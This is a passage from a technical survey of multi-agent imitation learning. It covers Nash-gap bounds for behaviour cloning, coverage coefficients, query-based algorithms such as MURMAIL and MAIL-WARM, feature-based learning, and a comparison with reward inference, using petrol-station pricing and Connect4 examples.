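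where $A_{\max}$ is the larger number of actions. (They add up the two players' gains from deviating instead of taking the larger one, which at most doubles the gap.) If deviations make some state ten times as common relative to the recordings, the copier may need a hundred times as many recordings. If a best response leads to a state that the recordings never reach, $C$ is infinite and the bound is empty.

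Knowing the transition probabilities doesn't solve the problem, although it would have helped in Tang and colleagues' counterexample, where the copied policy could have steered play back to recorded states. Freihaut and colleagues construct a zero-sum game in which a learner cannot recognise any such route. They prove that every method relying on recordings alone can end up with a Nash gap of order $1/(1-\gamma)$, however many recordings it has.

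They also suggest that cloning should work well if each expert's policy is the unique best response to the other's, because with unlimited data the copy matches the experts. But the copy can still differ from them in states that never appear in the data. In the petrol station example, undercutting is not the best response to the experts, but it is the best response to their copies, which have no data on how the experts react to being undercut.

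### Asking the experts during training

When recorded play isn't enough, the learner can run its current policy and ask the experts what they would do in the states it reaches. The difficulty is choosing which states to ask about.

MAIL-BRO, the simpler of Freihaut and colleagues' two algorithms, uses an oracle that returns a best response to any policy. In each round, the best response plays against the current copy, and the algorithm queries the expert for an action in one of the states they reach, then shifts the copy slightly towards that action. The number of queries needed for a Nash gap of $\varepsilon$ grows as $1/\varepsilon^4$. The oracle is a strong assumption because computing a best response requires knowing the rewards, and copying is meant to work without them.

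MURMAIL replaces the best response with an opponent that seeks out states where copy and expert disagree. For copy $\mu$ and expert $\mu^E$, this opponent's reward is the squared difference between their action probabilities. The algorithm can estimate it by asking the expert for two independent actions $A$ and $A'$ in the same state, since

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbf 1\{A=A'\}-2\mu(A\mid s)+\sum_a\mu(a\mid s)^2\Big]=\sum_a\big(\mu^E(a\mid s)-\mu(a\mid s)\big)^2.$$

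If even this opponent finds little disagreement, a player trying to exploit the copy won't find much either. But the bound on the number of queries grows as $1/\varepsilon^8$, so halving the tolerated gap multiplies the bound by 256. In a small test game, MURMAIL reduced the Nash gap where cloning failed completely, although cloning could be more efficient when the recordings covered the relevant states.

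Both algorithms need experts who can say what they would do in situations they normally avoid. This is easy when the expert is a program, but the owner of a petrol station might answer a question about a hypothetical price war differently from how they would act in a real one.

### Opponents who deviate against their own interest

The same group settled the question of coverage in a second paper, *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (Freihaut, Viano and colleagues, 2025). It uses $C_{\max}$, the largest coefficient over all possible copies. This measures whether the recordings cover every state that a best response to some copy could lead to, including states reached by moves that would be foolish against the real experts.

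In their three-state example, player 2 first chooses between a safe state, where nobody wins anything, and a version of matching pennies that slightly favours player 1. At equilibrium, player 2 always chooses the safe state, so the recordings contain no play of matching pennies. If player 1's copy plays that game badly, player 2 can profit by choosing it.

The printed proof seems to have a gap. It measures the copy's loss from the point where matching pennies begins, but in the two versions it compares, a copy that mixed evenly would be safe from the start of the game. Less balanced payoffs avoid this problem. Suppose player 1 wins 3 for matching on heads and 0.5 for matching on tails, and loses 1 for a mismatch. Player 1 then avoids losing on average only by showing heads between 25% and 33% of the time. If the two prizes are reversed, the range is 67% to 75%. A copy without data can't know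 which version it is in, and mixing evenly would lose 0.25 a round in either.

Freihaut and colleagues conclude that in some games, any method using only recordings needs at least on the order of $C_{\max}/\varepsilon^2$ of them. If one recording in 1,000 reaches the critical state and $\varepsilon=0.01$, that is about ten million recordings, ignoring constants. The upper bound for cloning grows as $C_{\max}^2/\varepsilon^2$. Cloning therefore has the best possible dependence on $\varepsilon$, but the two bounds differ by a factor of $C_{\max}$.

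When the learner can query the experts, the new algorithm MAIL-WARM also needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ queries, and it needs no best-response oracle. While one expert plays, the algorithm trains a separate opponent to reach each state at each step. It then records the expert's actions against a random selection of these opponents, repeats the process for the other expert, and clones both experts from the new recordings. The recordings cover nearly all the states that one player can reach by deviating, which are the only states that affect the Nash gap.

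In a 3 × 3 grid where two players race to a goal, more data didn't reduce the Nash gap of cloning. The gap was smaller when the recordings mixed several equilibria, because those recordings covered more states. MAIL-WARM and MURMAIL both reduced the gap, and MAIL-WARM needed far fewer queries than MURMAIL.

### When a close copy is good enough

In *Matching Multiple Experts*, Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026) ask what can be concluded about a copied policy from how closely it matches the experts. If the copy reproduces the frequency of every state and joint action exactly, and the experts visit every state, the copy is the experts' policy and its Nash gap is zero. If the experts leave some states unvisited, the gap can be of order $1/(1-\gamma)$ even when the match is exact, as in the petrol station example.

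Matching how often the experts visit each state is not enough to copy equilibrium play, even if they visit every state. In a three-state cooperative game, Bergerault and colleagues describe learned policies that spend a third of their time in each state, as the experts do, but get a reward of −1 per step instead of 2/3. One player could restore the experts' play by switching actions, so with a discount factor of 0.9 the Nash gap is at least 16.7. This is a problem when learning from positions alone, for instance from video that doesn't show the players' actions.

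They also prove that computing the smallest Nash gap compatible with a given matching error is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, even when the game is fully known. Someone about to use a copy would care more about the largest compatible gap, and for that they give an upper bound when the experts play dominant strategies, which are best whatever the others do. For $n$ players and an average copying error of $\epsilon$ in the states the experts visit, the Nash gap is then at most

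$$\frac{2n\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With two players, a discount factor of 0.9 and an error of 0.001, this is 0.4, compared with a largest possible gap of 20. States missing from the recordings do no harm here because a player facing the copy can do no better than play like the expert, which keeps the game close to the recordings.

For other games, they add a term $\delta(\epsilon)$ to the numerator, which measures how far best responses can move when the other players' policies change by $\epsilon$ in the recorded states. In the petrol station example, the copy agrees with the experts in every recorded state, yet the best response switches from always charging the high price to undercutting. The term then takes its maximum value, and the bound is useless. Noisy players respond more gradually to such changes, so Bergerault and colleagues argue that adding an entropy bonus to the game makes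 copying safer.

### Learning from similar states

All the sample bounds so far treat states as unrelated to each other. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (Viano, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that $d$ known features describe each state and action, and that when a player faces the experts, its expected rewards and transition probabilities are linear in these features.

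For cloning, a coefficient for the features replaces $C_{\max}$. A state missing from the recordings no longer makes the coefficient infinite if the recordings include other states with similar features. Good features keep only the differences between states that matter for choosing an action. If every state had the same features, the coefficient would be 1, its smallest possible value, but the copy couldn't act differently in different states. If the features didn't distinguish a price war from peace, the copy would learn to keep charging the high price during the war.

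Viano and colleagues also give a query algorithm whose bound grows as $H^7d^4/\varepsilon^2$, where $d$ is the number of features, and doesn't depend on the number of states. Its opponent looks for combinations of features that are rare in the data so far, so it doesn't need a separate target for each state. The racing grid has 72 states and four actions, so using one feature per state-action pair gives 288 features. Describing the players' relative positions instead takes 80 features, which makes the bound about 170 times smaller. On such a small grid, the bound is still no better than MAIL-WARM's, which is of order $H^7|S|^3A_{\max}^3/\varepsilon^2$, so the advantage appears only in much larger games.

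On the grid, cloning failed with both of these feature sets, although it fitted the recordings perfectly. With features from a linear neural network, its Nash gap went to zero. The query algorithm worked with both sets that cloning had failed on, and it was faster with the 80 features.

A version with deep neural networks reduced the Nash gap in Tic-Tac-Toe, but cloning did not. Computing the gap is impractical for Connect4, so the table gives the share of games that the copy of the first player won. The experts were perfect solvers, and the opponents included solvers with five levels of added noise.

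| Opponent | Copy trained with queries | Cloning |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate best response | 21% | 0% |
| Solver, noise level 1 | 32% | 0% |
| Solver, noise level 3 | 81% | 21% |
| Solver, noise level 5 | 97% | 54% |

The first player can always force a win in Connect4, so a copy that wins 21% of games against a strong opponent is still far from matching the expert. Cloning does much worse, even though the expert it imitates never makes a mistake.

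### Copying compared with inferring rewards

In principle, an observer who knows the reward can work out what to do in states that nobody has visited. Someone who knew the petrol stations' payoff table, for example, could work out that the right response in a price war is a low price. But as in the Stag Hunt, the recordings don't determine that table. A policy computed from a reward that simply favours high prices would keep charging them in a price war, like the worst copy. To do better, the observer needs an assumption that links the unseen state to the others, such as that profit is always margin times sales. A copier who relies on features needs the same kind of assumption.

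Inferring a reward can also be worse than copying when there are no unseen states. In an example by Tang and colleagues, two players earn 1 each if both choose the first action, 2 each if both choose the second, and nothing otherwise. The experts always choose the first. An observer might infer that matching on either action is worth 1 to each player, and compute the equilibrium in which both players choose each action with probability one half. In the true game, either player could then gain 0.25 by always choosing the second action, whereas copying the experts would leave neither player with any regret.

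Even the correct payoff table does not determine which equilibrium the players will choose. At the petrol stations, charging the low price from the first day is also an equilibrium, with a payoff of 10 to each station instead of 20. Copying the experts' policies preserves their choice of equilibrium, but the copies may fail when the environment changes, as they did in Freihaut and Ramponi's grid when an obstacle blocked the route.

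| Approach | What the observer needs |
|---|---|
| Cloning, if everyone will follow the copy | Recordings of the experts |
| Cloning, if players may deviate | Recordings that cover every state a profitable deviation from the copy could reach, or features that link those states to recorded ones |
| MALICE | Recordings that cover every state, and an environment in which to try deviations |
| BLADES, MURMAIL and MAIL-WARM | An environment to play in, and experts who answer in any state |
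| Inferring rewards | An accurate model of how the players choose, the transition probabilities, and either play against varied opponents or a known payoff structure |

An observer could combine the approaches by copying the experts where recordings are plentiful and computing a response from an inferred reward everywhere else. At the petrol stations, this would keep prices high and still respond to a rival that undercuts them, provided the inferred reward was accurate for price wars.
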